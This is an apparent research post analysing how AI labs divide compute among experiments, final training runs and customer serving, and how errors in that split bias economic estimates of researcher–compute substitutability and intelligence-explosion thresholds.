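- The developers of OPT-175B, Meta's attempt to replicate GPT-3, estimated the total cost at roughly twice that of the largest run.
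- About 63% of BLOOM's compute went to smaller models, which gives a factor of 2.7.

The upper limit of 4 is a judgment that a lab might need several large experiments before the final run.

OpenAI's figures for 2024 imply a factor of 10.4, because it spent $5 billion on R&D compute, including $480 million on final training runs. The factor is 8.1 for Z.ai and 4.4 for MiniMax, so all three are above the range. Applying the median of 2.2 to OpenAI's final runs would put its spending on experiments at about $580 million instead of $4.5 billion, and applying the upper limit of the range would put it at $1.4 billion.

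Part of the gap arises because the evidence for the multiplier combines measures of arithmetic, energy and money, while OpenAI's factor is a ratio of dollars. If OpenAI's experiments ran at half the utilization of its final runs, its factor would be 5.7 in FLOP, compared with 10.4 in dollars. That would remove about half of the gap between OpenAI's factor and the median, but the factor would still be above 4.

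Much of the remaining difference is probably due to scope. Cottier and colleagues wanted to estimate the cost of developing one model, so they had no reason to include research for its successors or for unrelated products, which a company's yearly budget does include. The models they studied were also trained between about 2020 and 2022, when post-training was a small part of the work. Olmo 3's factor of 5.6 is outside their range.

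However, Cottier and colleagues count fine-tuning as development outside the final run, while Denain and Wu include post-training in the final run. Using the same boundary for both would slightly widen the gap.

The 2024 multiplier may still be reasonable for GPT-3 or GPT-4, but it isn't suitable for a frontier lab's total budget today. Someone who knows only the cost of a recent final run could instead try multiplying it by 4 to 10, the approximate range across the three companies. The result would be very rough, because those companies' estimates are themselves uncertain and because the right factor depends on which models the lab trained that year.

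### What a chip count can test

A count of chips gives an independent check on the total from which the subtraction starts. OpenAI has disclosed that the data centers it rents had an electrical capacity of 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converted these figures to 103,000 H100 equivalents for 2023, 386,000 for 2024 and 1.74 million for 2025, using the power needs of Nvidia's chips and assumptions about which generations OpenAI was renting.

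The dollar check for 2025 works as follows:

1. If capacity grew by a steady percentage through the year, OpenAI had about 900,000 H100 equivalents on average.
2. Multiplying by the 8,760 hours in a year gives 7.9 billion chip-hours.
3. At $1.50 to $3.00 per hour, the bill would be between $12 billion and $24 billion.

Press reports put OpenAI's spending on cloud compute at $16 billion that year, or $2.03 per chip-hour. This is close to the typical rental price of an H100, so the total is believable. A claim that OpenAI spent $40 billion on compute in 2025 would fail this price check.

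The 2024 total fits less well. The same method gives an average of 214,000 H100 equivalents, or 1.9 billion chip-hours, so spending of $6.8 billion implies a price of about $3.60 per hour. The total may be too high, perhaps because it includes some spending on data or because OpenAI amortized its research compute over less than two years. The average chip count could also be too low if OpenAI added most of its chips early in the year, in which case the implied price would be lower. Older chips may also have cost more than H100s per unit of arithmetic. The mismatch is a reason to be less confident in the $6.8 billion estimate, but not enough to justify replacing it.

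Timing causes a similar problem for Anthropic. An internal OpenAI memo put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025, or about 70% of OpenAI's, yet Anthropic's cloud bill for the year was reportedly just over 40% of OpenAI's. Epoch AI suggests that Anthropic's spending may have risen sharply late in the year. The yearly bill covers every month, so it would reflect a late increase less than the December capacity figure does.

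A chip count doesn't show how a lab divides its compute. A lab could use the same 900,000 chips for experiments 10% or 90% of the time, and the chips could draw much the same power either way. Epoch AI's roughly even split for OpenAI in 2025 comes from reported financial figures, so it can't independently confirm a split that an analyst has calculated from those same figures.

The count also omits the chips that Microsoft uses to sell access to OpenAI's models. Epoch AI thinks including them would raise OpenAI's total by around 25%, and by 50% at most. All of this extra compute is for serving, so an R&D share of 50% would fall to 40%, or to 33% if the increase were 50%.

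### The split assumed in AI 2027

The compute forecast for AI 2027, from April 2025, gives a full allocation for a leading AI company, modeled on OpenAI. Dean assumed the following shares of compute:

| Use | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | Last quarter of 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 40% | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Synthetic data | 20% | 20% | 20% | 22% |
| Research experiments | 4% | 5% | 6% | 35% |
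| Running AI researchers | 1% | 3% | 4% | 6% |
| Serving customers | 33% | 30% | 28% | 13% |
| Monitoring | 2% | 2% | 2% | 4% |

Dean's forecast of total compute has held up fairly well. He expected the company to use an average of 1 million H100 equivalents in 2025, close to the 900,000 calculated above for OpenAI. His spending forecasts of $12.5 billion for 2025 and $30 billion for 2026 were too low. OpenAI spent about $16 billion in 2025 and in 2026 expected to spend $50 billion that year.

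Dean's forecast of how compute would be divided has been less accurate. He expected serving to take 30% of compute in 2025, but reported figures put it at about half. He also expected the share for R&D to rise slightly from 2024 to 2025, but OpenAI's seems to have fallen from about three-quarters to about half. This doesn't disprove his numbers for late 2027, because they depend on AI automating most research, which would give a lab good reason to move chips away from serving customers.

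Dean's figure for experiments is hard to reconcile with the logs. He estimates that experiments took 6% of compute in 2024, excluding serving and monitoring, whereas they took 68% of the energy for Olmo 3 when data generation is counted separately. The data categories are closer, at 31% for Dean and about 17% for Olmo 3. Some of the difference in experiments must come from Dean's broad category of training runs, which includes work AI2 would log as development.

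But Dean may also have overestimated the size of the runs. His 40% for training assumes a single pre-training run on 100,000 H100s for four months in 2024, plus another 100,000 doing reinforcement learning for two and a half months. The midpoint estimate for GPT-4.5, the most expensive OpenAI run that Epoch AI counted for that year, is about 63,000 H100s for four months. Dean puts OpenAI's compute spending at $5.4 billion, and 40% of that is $2.2 billion, more than four times the estimated cost of the final training runs of OpenAI's released models.

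The low starting point strongly affects the forecast. Experiments grow over 500-fold, from about 10,000 H100 equivalents in 2024 to more than 5 million in late 2027. Total compute grows 60-fold, and the rest comes from the ninefold rise in the experiment share. If experiments already took about two-thirds of compute in 2024, as Epoch AI's broader definition implies, their share could rise by a factor of 1.5 at most, and experiment compute could grow only about 90-fold. An analyst who applied the growth rate from Dean's table to Epoch AI's starting amount would forecast more experiment compute than the company's chips could supply.

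### A checklist for published splits

1. Write the share as a fraction and identify what is on the bottom. It may be final runs, R&D compute, all compute or all spending.
2. Find the unit. If the work ran on several generations of chips, convert the hours before comparing them.
3. Look for the items that could go on either side, especially synthetic data, reinforcement-learning trials and unreleased models. Recalculate the share with the largest one moved.
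4. Check whether the figure covers one model, a family of models or a company's whole year. For a single year, see whether moving one large run across the year-end would change the answer.
5. Trace each number to a log, a set of accounts or somebody's assumption. Two estimates that use the same leaked document count as one piece of evidence.
6. Multiply the lab's average number of chips by the hours in the period and a plausible price. If the result is far from the reported total, resolve that difference before dividing the total into parts.

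## How a wrong split distorts the researcher-or-compute question

The simplest way to assess whether a lab depends more on researchers or on compute is to compare what it spends on each. OpenAI spent about $700 million on salaries in 2024, according to The Information, but there are at least five different figures for its compute spending that year. The compute figures in the table are from Epoch AI, as is the assumption that OpenAI amortized research compute over two years.

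| Compute counted | Amount | Labor's share of salaries plus compute | Salaries ÷ compute | Progress from ten times the labor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported research line | $1 billion | 41% | 0.70 | 2.6 times |
| Research line before amortization | $2 billion | 26% | 0.35 | 1.8 times |
| Experiments | $4.5 billion | 13% | 0.16 | 1.4 times |
| R&D compute | $5 billion | 12% | 0.14 | 1.3 times |
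| All compute | $6.8 billion | 9% | 0.10 | 1.2 times |

The last column holds compute fixed and uses labor's share of cost as the labor exponent in a Cobb-Douglas production function. This share equals labor's output elasticity (the percentage by which output rises when labor rises by 1%) only if the lab takes input prices as given, minimizes its costs, and has constant returns to scale.

For OpenAI in 2024, counting too little compute distorts labor's share more than counting too much. Using the $4.5 billion for experiments instead of the $1 billion research line lowers that share by 28 percentage points. Adding final training runs and all inference lowers it by only another 4 points, because serving customers was still a fairly small part of the company's compute.

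The $700 million also understates the cost of labor, since AI researchers receive much of their pay in stock. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* assumes that salary is 40% of total compensation. At that rate, OpenAI's staff cost $1.75 billion, and labor's share in the experiments row rises from 13% to 28%. This fits the audited accounts, which leave $2.8 billion of R&D expenses for pay, stock and data after $5 billion of compute. However, the $700 million may include salaries for people who don't do research.

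All of these shares are far below the 70% that *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* takes from US data on research in general. With an exponent of 0.7, ten times the labor would give five times the progress. The paper defends this figure partly by arguing that AI could take over some work that R&D budgets now list outside labor. An AI lab's spending on chips that run research agents can be reclassified in a similar way, because those agents do the work of researchers. If $1 billion of the $4.5 billion had gone to such agents, counting it as labor would raise labor's share from 13% to 33%. The real amount in 2024 was probably tiny, but it will matter for later years.

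### A disputed ratio of wages to research compute

In an online discussion of an early version of Whitfill and Wu's paper, one commenter guessed that Anthropic would get 1.5 times the research output from doubling its researchers, but only 1.18 times from doubling its GPUs. In a Cobb-Douglas function, those guesses make labor's exponent about 2.5 times compute's, so a lab that minimized its costs would spend about 2.5 times as much on researchers as on research compute. The commenter put the actual ratio at around 0.28, about a ninth of that, and suspected that one of the model's assumptions was wrong.

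The reply gave a ratio of 0.7, based on OpenAI's $700 million for salaries and $1 billion for research compute. That would shrink the mismatch to a factor of about 3.5. But the $1 billion was an amortized charge that left out the $3 billion OpenAI listed as training. Another commenter pointed out that $3 billion would pay for 50 models the size of GPT-4, so much of the "training" was probably experiments. Dividing the salaries by $4.5 billion instead gives a ratio of 0.16 and a mismatch of about a factor of 16. Using $1.75 billion for staff and the same compute figure gives a ratio of 0.39 and a factor of about 6.

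The mismatch could mean that the guesses about doubling were wrong, or that labs don't choose their inputs the way the model assumes. The first commenter suggested several reasons why labs might not. Anthropic gets some of its compute through partnerships, such as Amazon's investment, and may not pay market prices for it. A fast-growing lab may also be limited by how quickly it can train and manage new staff, whatever their wages. And labs may buy compute to earn revenue, or stockpile it for a time when AI can do the research. Chips bought to earn revenue don't belong in the comparison, so in that case the mismatch would come from the split rather than from the lab's behavior.

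Later figures for Anthropic itself are closer to the reply. Epoch AI estimates that the company spent $2.9 billion on staff and $4.1 billion on R&D compute in 2025, a staff-to-compute ratio of 0.71. Using all $6.8 billion of Anthropic's compute spending instead lowers the ratio to 0.43. Both ratios still include final training runs and staff who work outside research.

### How overcounting supports opposite conclusions

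Overcounting experiment compute can make researchers look either more or less important, depending on how an analyst uses the number. Suppose a lab has one unit of experiment compute and one unit of labor, each accounting for half of its research costs. Its true σ and the weight a are both 0.5. Experiments use 40% of the lab's compute, so an analyst who mistakes the total for experiment compute counts 2.5 units.

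If the analyst already has a value for a, perhaps from another study, they would naturally enter 2.5 as K. The lab then seems to have plenty of chips for each researcher, so researchers look scarce and hiring more of them looks very productive.

Another analyst might instead infer the importance of compute from the budget. Compute appears to take 71% of research costs instead of 50%. The production function can be written in terms of that share, θ, with compute fixed and labor rising from L₀ to L:

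Y/Y₀ = [θ + (1−θ)(L/L₀)^ρ]^(1/ρ)

A larger θ leaves less for extra labor to contribute, so compute looks like the main constraint.

| Compute figure and method | Output with 10 times the labor | Ceiling as labor grows |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment compute, either method | 1.8 times today's | 2.0 times today's |
| Total compute, entered as K | 2.8 times today's | 3.5 times today's |
| Total compute, used to calculate θ | 1.3 times today's | 1.4 times today's |

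Two analysts who start with the same wrong total and agree on σ could therefore still disagree by a factor of 2.5 about how much automated labor could speed up research, and correcting the compute figure removes that disagreement.

### How a changing experiment share biases σ

The examples so far took σ as known. Estimating it requires data on how labs respond when the price of researchers changes relative to the price of chips. Let w be the wage and r the price of a unit of compute. A lab that minimizes its costs adjusts its inputs until an extra dollar spent on either one yields the same extra output. With the constant-elasticity function, this gives:

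K/L = [(a/(1−a)) × (w/r)]^σ

Taking logarithms turns the relationship into a straight line:

ln(K/L) = c + σ ln(w/r), with c = σ ln(a/(1−a))

An analyst can collect observations for several labs and years, plot ln(K/L) against ln(w/r), and fit a line by regression. The slope is the estimate of σ.

Now suppose the analyst only has total compute, which equals K/s, where s is the experiment share. The equation for the measured data becomes:

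ln((K/s)/L) = c + σ ln(w/r) − ln s

If s never changes, −ln s is a constant and affects only the intercept, so the estimate of σ is still correct but the estimate of a is not. With s at 0.4 and σ at 0.5, an analyst who calculated a from the intercept would get 0.86 when the true value was 0.5.

A changing share is more serious if it moves together with relative prices. The regression then attributes part of the change in s to the change in w/r:

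Estimated σ = true σ − Cov(ln s, ln(w/r)) / Var(ln(w/r))

Cov is the covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to rise together and negative when one tends to fall as the other rises. Var is the variance, which measures how spread out a quantity is. The fraction is the slope from a regression of ln s on ln(w/r).

Suppose w/r rises tenfold over the period and the true σ is 0.5. Experiment compute per researcher then rises by a factor of √10, or about 3.2. Suppose also that ln s changes linearly with ln(w/r).

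| Experiment share, s | Change in total compute per researcher | Estimated σ |
|---|---|---|
| Stays constant | Rises 3.2-fold | 0.50 |
| Falls from 0.8 to 0.2 | Rises 12.6-fold | 1.10 |
| Rises from 0.2 to 0.8 | Falls by 21% | −0.10 |

When the share falls, complements look like substitutes. With a at 0.5 and compute fixed, 100 times as much labor would double output if σ is 0.5, but would raise it about 13-fold if σ is 1.10.

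When the share rises, the estimate is −0.10, but negative values are impossible in this model. By coincidence, Whitfill and Wu reported the same value as one of their two estimates. An analyst who gets a negative value should suspect the data or the model, but might instead round it up to zero and conclude that chips and researchers work only in fixed proportions.

The bias is larger when relative prices move less. If s falls from 0.8 to 0.2, the estimate is 1.76 when w/r rises threefold and 0.80 when w/r rises a hundredfold. A short series of recent data is therefore especially prone to this bias, because the share can change a lot in the two or three years after a product becomes popular.

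This can happen even if nothing links the share to wages or chip prices, because compute became cheaper over the same years that AI labs acquired hundreds of millions of users. Adding a time trend to the regression would remove a steady change in ln s, but it would also remove the steady fall in compute prices, leaving only small year-to-year movements from which to estimate σ.

### Recent changes at OpenAI and Anthropic

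The share of OpenAI's compute used for experiments seems to have fallen from 66% in 2024 to about 51% in 2025. The 2025 figure is Epoch AI's projected $9 billion for R&D compute, minus $500 million for final training runs, divided by a total budget of about $17 billion. Epoch AI describes OpenAI's $50 billion commitment for 2026 as roughly triple that budget.

Suppose w/r rose by half between the two years and the true σ was 0.5. An analyst using total compute would estimate σ at 1.14. A serious study would need more than two observations from one company, but in this example a fall of 15 percentage points is enough to move the estimate past 1.

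The direction is less clear at Anthropic. Its compute and infrastructure expense rose 3.8-fold between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, while its revenue rose 14-fold, according to filing figures reported by EconoTimes. This suggests that spending on serving customers grew faster than total compute spending, which would mean that research's share fell.

But serving also became cheaper relative to revenue. At the 40% margin reported for 2025, Anthropic would have had about 70% of its compute spending left after serving customers in the first half of that year. A year later, that share would have fallen to 45% if its margin was 70%, but risen slightly to 73% if its margin was 85%. If we treat the remainder as research compute and again assume a true σ of 0.5 and a 50% rise in w/r, the estimate from total compute would be about 1.6 at the 70% margin and 0.4 at the 85% margin.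 An analyst who doesn't know Anthropic's margin therefore can't tell whether to correct the estimate up or down.

An analyst can still calculate how large a change in s would overturn a result. If the estimate is above 1 and w/r rose by a factor of G, the true σ is 1 or lower whenever s fell by a factor of at least G^(estimate − 1). For an estimate of 1.10 and a tenfold rise in w/r, that factor is only 1.26, so a fall in s from 0.8 to about 0.64 would be enough. For an estimate of 1.5 and the same rise, the factor is 3.2, and the analyst can judge whether s could plausibly have fallen that much.

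Measuring compute in dollars instead of physical units creates a separate bias. The left side of the regression should contain a quantity, such as chip-hours or FLOP. If the analyst uses spending instead, a fall in the price of compute lowers the measure even when the lab runs just as many experiments. With steady wages, the estimated slope is σ − 1, so a true σ of 0.5 appears as −0.5.

### Final training runs left in the measure

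An analyst who removes serving compute but can't identify the final training runs will use R&D compute as K. The bias formula still applies, but s is now the share of R&D compute that goes to experiments.

At OpenAI that share was about 90% in 2024 and perhaps 94% in 2025. Under the same assumptions, using R&D compute would give an estimate for σ of 0.38, compared with the true value of 0.5 and the 1.14 from total compute. Including final runs therefore causes a much smaller error than including serving, and here it makes the estimate too low rather than too high. If final runs instead take a growing share of R&D compute, the estimate is too high.

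Final runs can distort the estimate more over longer periods. If a lab's final runs fall from a half to a fifth of R&D compute while w/r rises tenfold, experiments rise from 50% to 80% of measured compute, and a true σ of 0.5 appears as 0.30. Both values imply that researchers and compute are complements, but they give different ceilings on progress from extra labor. With a at 0.5, the ceiling is 2.0 times today's output at the true value and about 1.3 times at the estimate.

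### Differences between labs

A study that pools several labs has a further problem, because the share of compute used for experiments differs between labs and changes over time. Epoch AI's breakdown of company spending lets readers compare labor's share of spending with and without the compute used to serve customers.

| Company and period | Staff | R&D compute | All compute | Labor's share using R&D compute | Labor's share using all compute |
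|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | $2.9 billion | $4.1 billion | $6.8 billion | 41% | 30% |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $48 million | $142 million | $180 million | 25% | 21% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $72 million | $183 million | $192 million | 28% | 27% |

Anthropic appears to rely on labor considerably more than Z.ai does when only R&D compute is counted, but the two look almost the same when all compute is included. Including all compute lowers Anthropic's labor share by 11 percentage points and hardly changes Z.ai's, because Z.ai had few customers to serve. Staff costs here cover whole companies, so part of Anthropic's high share may come from its sales and support staff.

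The same differences can bias σ. Suppose an analyst compares Anthropic with Z.ai in a single year, and w/r is three times as high at Anthropic because it pays higher wages. R&D takes 60% of compute at Anthropic and 95% at Z.ai, so the lab with the higher relative wage also has the lower R&D share. If the true σ were 0.5, the analyst would estimate 0.92.

Counting final runs as research compute can instead bias the estimate of σ downward. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs account for 9.6% of R&D compute spending at OpenAI and 22.6% at MiniMax. If w/r were three times as high at OpenAI as at MiniMax, a comparison based on R&D compute would give an estimate of 0.36 when the true σ is 0.5. MiniMax's percentage is very uncertain, so this correction is too.

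Economists usually use firm fixed effects to handle lasting differences between companies. These give each company its own intercept, so the regression compares each lab only with itself in other years. Whitfill and Wu do this, and it removes the bias from a lab whose research share is always high or always low. Fixed effects don't help if one lab's share falls as its products become popular while another's stays constant, because a single intercept can't represent a changing share.

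### Growth accounting and the return to research

Some studies estimate how much progress a given increase in research effort produces, without first estimating σ. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* uses this approach to ask whether AI progress could keep accelerating without growth in other inputs, such as human labor and training compute. When algorithmic efficiency improves at a steady rate, the paper measures the return to research as:

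Return to research = g_A / g_R

Here g_A is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency, and g_R is the growth rate of research effort. Both are logarithmic rates, so a quantity that triples each year has a growth rate of ln 3, or 1.10. Research effort combines three inputs, weighted by their shares of R&D spending:

g_R = (labor share × labor growth) + (experiment share × experiment compute growth) + (inference share × growth in inference for research)

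The experiment share in this formula is a share of R&D spending, including pay, whereas s is a share of compute. For OpenAI in 2024, s was 66%, but experiments made up 72% of the combined cost of experiments and staff if total pay was $1.75 billion.

Overstating the growth of experiment compute makes the estimate of g_R too high and the estimated return to research too low, so the lab appears to need more effort for each improvement than it does. Total compute can substitute for experiment compute in this estimate if the experiment share s is constant, because the two then grow at the same rate. If s is falling, total compute grows faster than experiment compute, and using it overstates the growth rate.

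*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* assumes that algorithmic efficiency, research staff and experiment compute all triple each year, which gives a return of 1. It bases the experiment compute figure on growth of about 3.3-fold a year in the total number of AI chips worldwide. That total includes chips that serve customers and chips at companies that don't develop frontier models, so its growth is a weak guide to how fast any lab's experiment compute grew.

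The paper then calculates how useful better AI would have to be for progress to accelerate by itself. It measures AI capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. With a return of 1, each additional point on the index would have to raise research effort by at least 15%. The table shows how that threshold changes with the growth of experiment compute. It weights labor at 30% and experiments at 70%, keeps the tripling of staff and algorithmic efficiency, and leaves out inference for research.

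| Yearly growth in experiment compute | g_R | Return to research | Gain needed per index point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 0.81 | 1.35 | 11% |
| 3-fold | 1.10 | 1.00 | 15% |
| 4-fold | 1.30 | 0.85 | 18% |

The paper's rough estimate of the actual gain is 9% per point, based on Anthropic engineers' reports that Claude made them four times as productive. The paper describes that productivity figure as very likely too high. All three thresholds are above 9%, but the margin is much narrower in the first row. If experiment compute doubled each year but an analyst entered fourfold growth, self-sustaining acceleration would seem further away than it was.

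OpenAI's figures imply a smaller error. Its average number of chips rose about 4.2-fold between 2024 and 2025. If a chip-hour cost the same for research and serving, the fall in s from 66% to 51% means experiment chips rose about 3.2-fold. Under the table's other assumptions, the calculated return is 0.82 using total chips and 0.95 using experiment chips.

Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts growth in total compute spending at fourfold a year for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI. To measure research effort with either rate, an analyst would first have to remove spending on serving customers and then adjust for prices, since a dollar buys more computation each year. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* found no ready-made price index that suits AI research, because compute prices fall quickly while wages do not. Removing customer service may lower the growth rate, while adjusting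 for cheaper computation raises it, so an uncorrected rate could be too high or too low.

An overcount also gives compute too much weight. If staff doubles in a year while compute grows fourfold, counting $6.8 billion of OpenAI's 2024 costs as research compute instead of $4.5 billion lowers the return from 0.92 to 0.88, even with the growth rates unchanged. The effect is modest because experiments already make up most of the budget.

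Leaving out inference for research instead makes g_R too low. OpenAI's 100-fold increase in the share of research compute going to internal coding inference would have added at least 0.09 to g_R over six months, even with a weight of 2%. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* leaves this increase out of its calculation because the spending shares are unknown and its estimate of algorithmic progress comes from 2024, before the increase.

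The uncertainty about g_A is even larger. Estimates cited in the paper range from 1.5-fold growth in efficiency a year for pre-training at small scale to tenfold for all the methods that go into a model. With tenfold growth and the paper's other assumptions, the return to research is 2.1 and the threshold is 7%, which is below the estimated 9%. Better data on experiment compute would therefore narrow the range of answers, but settling whether the threshold has been crossed would also require better data on algorithmic progress.

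## How published estimates handled the split

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu published the first estimate of σ for AI research in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, which covers OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Google DeepMind from 2014 to 2024. They set each lab's research compute in each year at one-third of the compute used to train its models, and used no data on what most of the labs spent on experiments.

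### How Whitfill and Wu built their data

The one-third ratio comes from OpenAI's reported 2024 spending of $1 billion on research compute and $3 billion on training. Whitfill and Wu applied it to all four labs throughout the period, and call research compute their coarsest variable.

| Variable | Source | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Epoch AI's estimates for notable models, added up by year | No change in years without a major release |
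| Research compute | One-third of training compute | OpenAI's 2024 ratio holds for every lab and year |
| Labor | Headcounts from PitchBook, a business database | Researchers are a constant share of staff |
| Wages | Accounts of DeepMind (2014–2023) and OpenAI (2016–2018), then job postings, salary websites and news reports | Salary is a constant 40% of total pay |
| Price of compute | Cloud rental prices, converted to FLOP per dollar | A guess at each lab's mix of chips |

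Only the staff costs in DeepMind's and OpenAI's accounts are company records. The sample is also very small. The data start in 2014 for DeepMind, 2016 for OpenAI, 2022 for Anthropic and 2023 for DeepSeek. That makes 25 company-years, but the main regressions have 27 observations.

Whitfill and Wu's calculation starts from the FLOP of training runs, so it excludes the compute used to serve customers. They used final training runs as a stand-in for research compute instead of subtracting them. On Epoch AI's figures, OpenAI spent about 9.4 times as much on experiments as on final runs in 2024, which is about 28 times the ratio implied by the one-third rule.

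A reader of an early version also noticed the mismatch. The method put OpenAI's research compute at about $30 million, when the company had spent at least $1 billion. Whitfill and Wu replied that the estimate of σ is still correct if the error is unrelated to relative prices, the condition in the bias formula given earlier. They accepted that the gap should make people less sure of the result.

### Results under the two models

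Both models describe how fast a lab's algorithms improve:

Ȧ = c × A^φ × F(K, L)^n

A is the quality of the algorithms, Ȧ is the rate at which it rises, and c is a constant. F is the constant-elasticity function of research compute and labor. The exponent φ determines whether ideas become easier or harder to find as algorithms improve, and n, which is at most 1, accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work.

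The baseline model uses research compute as K. Whitfill and Wu estimate σ as the slope in the regression of ln(K/L) on ln(w/r) described in the previous section, with a separate intercept for each company. They assume that AI did none of the labor before 2025.

Their second model replaces K with the number of experiments a lab can run near the size of its frontier models:

E = x × K/T

T is training compute, and x measures how well researchers can extrapolate from small runs. If they can learn what they need from runs a thousandth of full size, x is 1,000. Each experiment costs more as T grows, so the regression gains a term:

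ln(K/L) = constant + σ ln(w/r) + (1−σ) ln T

The table gives two standard errors after most estimates. The first allows for related errors within each company, and the second also reflects the authors' uncertainty about the data.

| Version | Observations | σ with research compute | σ with frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main result | 27 | 2.58 (0.34; 0.66) | −0.10 (0.18; 0.42) |
| 2020 onward | 16 | 1.49 (0.67; 0.63) | −0.77 (0.46; 0.57) |
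| Without 2024 | 23 | 2.64 (0.45; 0.45) | −0.13 (0.13; 0.42) |
| DeepMind only | 11 | 2.30 (0.56; 0.81) | −0.01 (0.28; 0.42) |
| Different compute prices | 27 | 0.89 (0.10; 0.12) | −0.13 (0.12; 0.16) |
| Local wages as an instrument | 27 | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |

In the main result, the baseline estimate of σ is well above 1, even with the larger standard error. The second estimate is negative, which the model doesn't allow, but it is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Taken literally, a σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra frontier experiments.

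The two economic models differ because chips became much cheaper relative to wages while frontier AI models became much larger. Labs used far more compute per employee as compute became cheaper, which looks like substitution. But near-frontier experiments became more expensive relative to wages, and labs kept paying for them instead of replacing them with staff, which looks like complementarity.

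Whitfill and Wu describe the other versions as qualitatively similar, but the baseline estimate of 0.89 is below 1, while the headline figure is above it. They describe the change behind the baseline estimate only as an adjustment to how they calculate compute prices. The estimate from 2020 onward is also less than one standard error above 1. The case for strong substitution is therefore weaker than the headline figure suggests.

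σ matters so much to Whitfill and Wu because it changes the condition for a software intelligence explosion. They suppose that AI can replace human researchers and that better algorithms let a lab run more copies of the AI on the same chips. If σ is above 1, growth becomes explosive when φ + n is greater than 1. If σ is exactly 1, φ + (1−a)n must be greater than 1, which is harder to meet because labor has a smaller weight. If σ is below 1, φ alone must be greater than 1. Whitfill and Wu find φ above 1 implausible, since a fixed number of human researchers would then be enough to cause an explosion.

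### Final-run size on both sides of the regression

In the second model, training compute (T) sets the size of a frontier experiment. It also determines research compute (K), which is always T/3. The number of frontier experiments, x × K/T, is therefore x/3 for every lab in every year. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge in a footnote that this could make their second estimate badly wrong.

Substituting T/3 for K and rearranging the regression gives:

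ln L = constant − σ ln(w/r) + σ ln T

Research compute no longer appears in the equation, so the second estimate of σ depends only on how headcount changed with relative prices, after allowing for the size of the final runs. It does not show whether labs ran more or fewer experiments. The regression's R² of 0.98 is high partly because ln T is on both sides.

A random error in T, the size of final runs, makes the baseline estimate less precise but doesn't bias it. In the second model, the same error weakens the measured link between final runs and headcount, and part of that link shows up in the coefficient on relative prices instead. Since final runs grew as compute became cheaper, this biases the estimate of σ downward.

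Suppose the second model is right and the true σ is 0.5. Suppose also that T rises 3% for each 1% rise in w/r, and that 40% of the remaining variation in measured T is error. The estimate from the second model would then be −0.10, as in the paper, and the baseline regression would give 2.0. Moderate complementarity and noisy data could produce results much like the published ones.

Errors in the ratio of experiments to final runs can affect both estimates. At OpenAI that ratio may have risen from 9.4 in 2024 to about 17 in 2025, if final runs again cost around $500 million. The baseline estimate of 2.58 would drop to 1 only if the ratio had fallen about 38-fold for each tenfold rise in w/r. A fall that large seems unlikely but is possible, since final runs grew over the decade from tiny jobs to ones that filled whole data centers. The baseline conclusion can hold even if the compute split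 is fairly inaccurate, but the second estimate depends almost entirely on that split.

### Limitations, objections and replies

Whitfill and Wu acknowledge several weaknesses in their study. They don't know which model is correct, their data are unreliable, and the growth of training compute explains much of the variation. They also treat all workers as equally skilled. Wages may be a result of how labs use compute as well as a cause of it. For example, if researchers become better at using chips, both their pay and their use of compute may rise.

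To deal with this last problem, they used local wages for skilled workers to predict what each lab paid. This helps only if local wages affect a lab's use of compute solely through the wages it pays. The estimates barely changed, but the prediction was weak in the second model, with an F-statistic of 9.9, just below the minimum of 10 that economists often use.

In the discussion of the early version, Whitfill and Wu said they would choose the frontier model if they had to pick one. They reasoned that if the baseline were correct, adding training compute to the regression shouldn't change the estimate of σ, but they conceded that this test was far from conclusive. The test is especially weak in these data because training compute is already part of the regression's outcome variable, so adding it again could change the estimate even if the baseline were correct.

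One critic argued that low substitutability would not necessarily prevent an explosion, because more efficient software lets the same chips run more experiments as well as more AI researchers. The condition then becomes φ + n > 1 for any value of σ. Whitfill and Wu agreed that this holds in the baseline model. The argument doesn't work directly in the frontier model, because better algorithms raise the effective size of frontier runs as much as that of experiments. A lab could get around this for a while by keeping its frontier AI models at a fixed capability and training them with less and less compute.

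This exchange also exposed a problem with the baseline estimate. If algorithms improve, the same compute can do more, so Whitfill and Wu had understated the fall in its effective price. They reran the regression with algorithmic efficiency doubling every eight months. The size of such a correction depends on whether the quantity of compute is adjusted along with its price. If w/r otherwise doubled every year, adjusting only the price would lower an estimate of 2.58 to 1.03. Adjusting both, as the model requires, would lower it to 1.63. Adjusting both moves the estimate toward 1 but can't move it past 1.

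Other readers, including the commenter who compared wages with compute spending, questioned whether labs choose inputs in the way the regression requires. Whitfill agreed that hiring very quickly may be costly and that large buyers of chips may get discounts. If those effects changed over time, they would bias the estimate of σ even with perfect data on experiment compute. He also agreed that σ itself might change, in which case progress could accelerate for a time and then stall.

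Later work has treated the paper's findings cautiously. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which Whitfill and Wu helped write, calls them inconclusive. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) conclude from the paper only that the limited data suggest a software-driven explosion is impossible if experiments must grow in proportion to frontier runs. They consider it unclear whether experiments must grow this way, since researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small runs.

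### Growth accounting with total compute spending

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated the return to research, r, instead of σ. This is the ratio g_A / g_R from the previous section, which for a lab with two inputs becomes:

r = g_A / [ε g_K + (1−ε) g_L]

Here g_A, g_K and g_L are the logarithmic growth rates of software efficiency, experiment compute and labor, and ε is the elasticity of research effort with respect to compute. The calculation uses 1.3 for g_K and 0.85 for g_L, based on OpenAI's figures from 2022 to 2025, and 1.1 for g_A, from an outside estimate. At these rates, experiment compute grew about 3.7-fold a year, labor 2.3-fold and software efficiency threefold.

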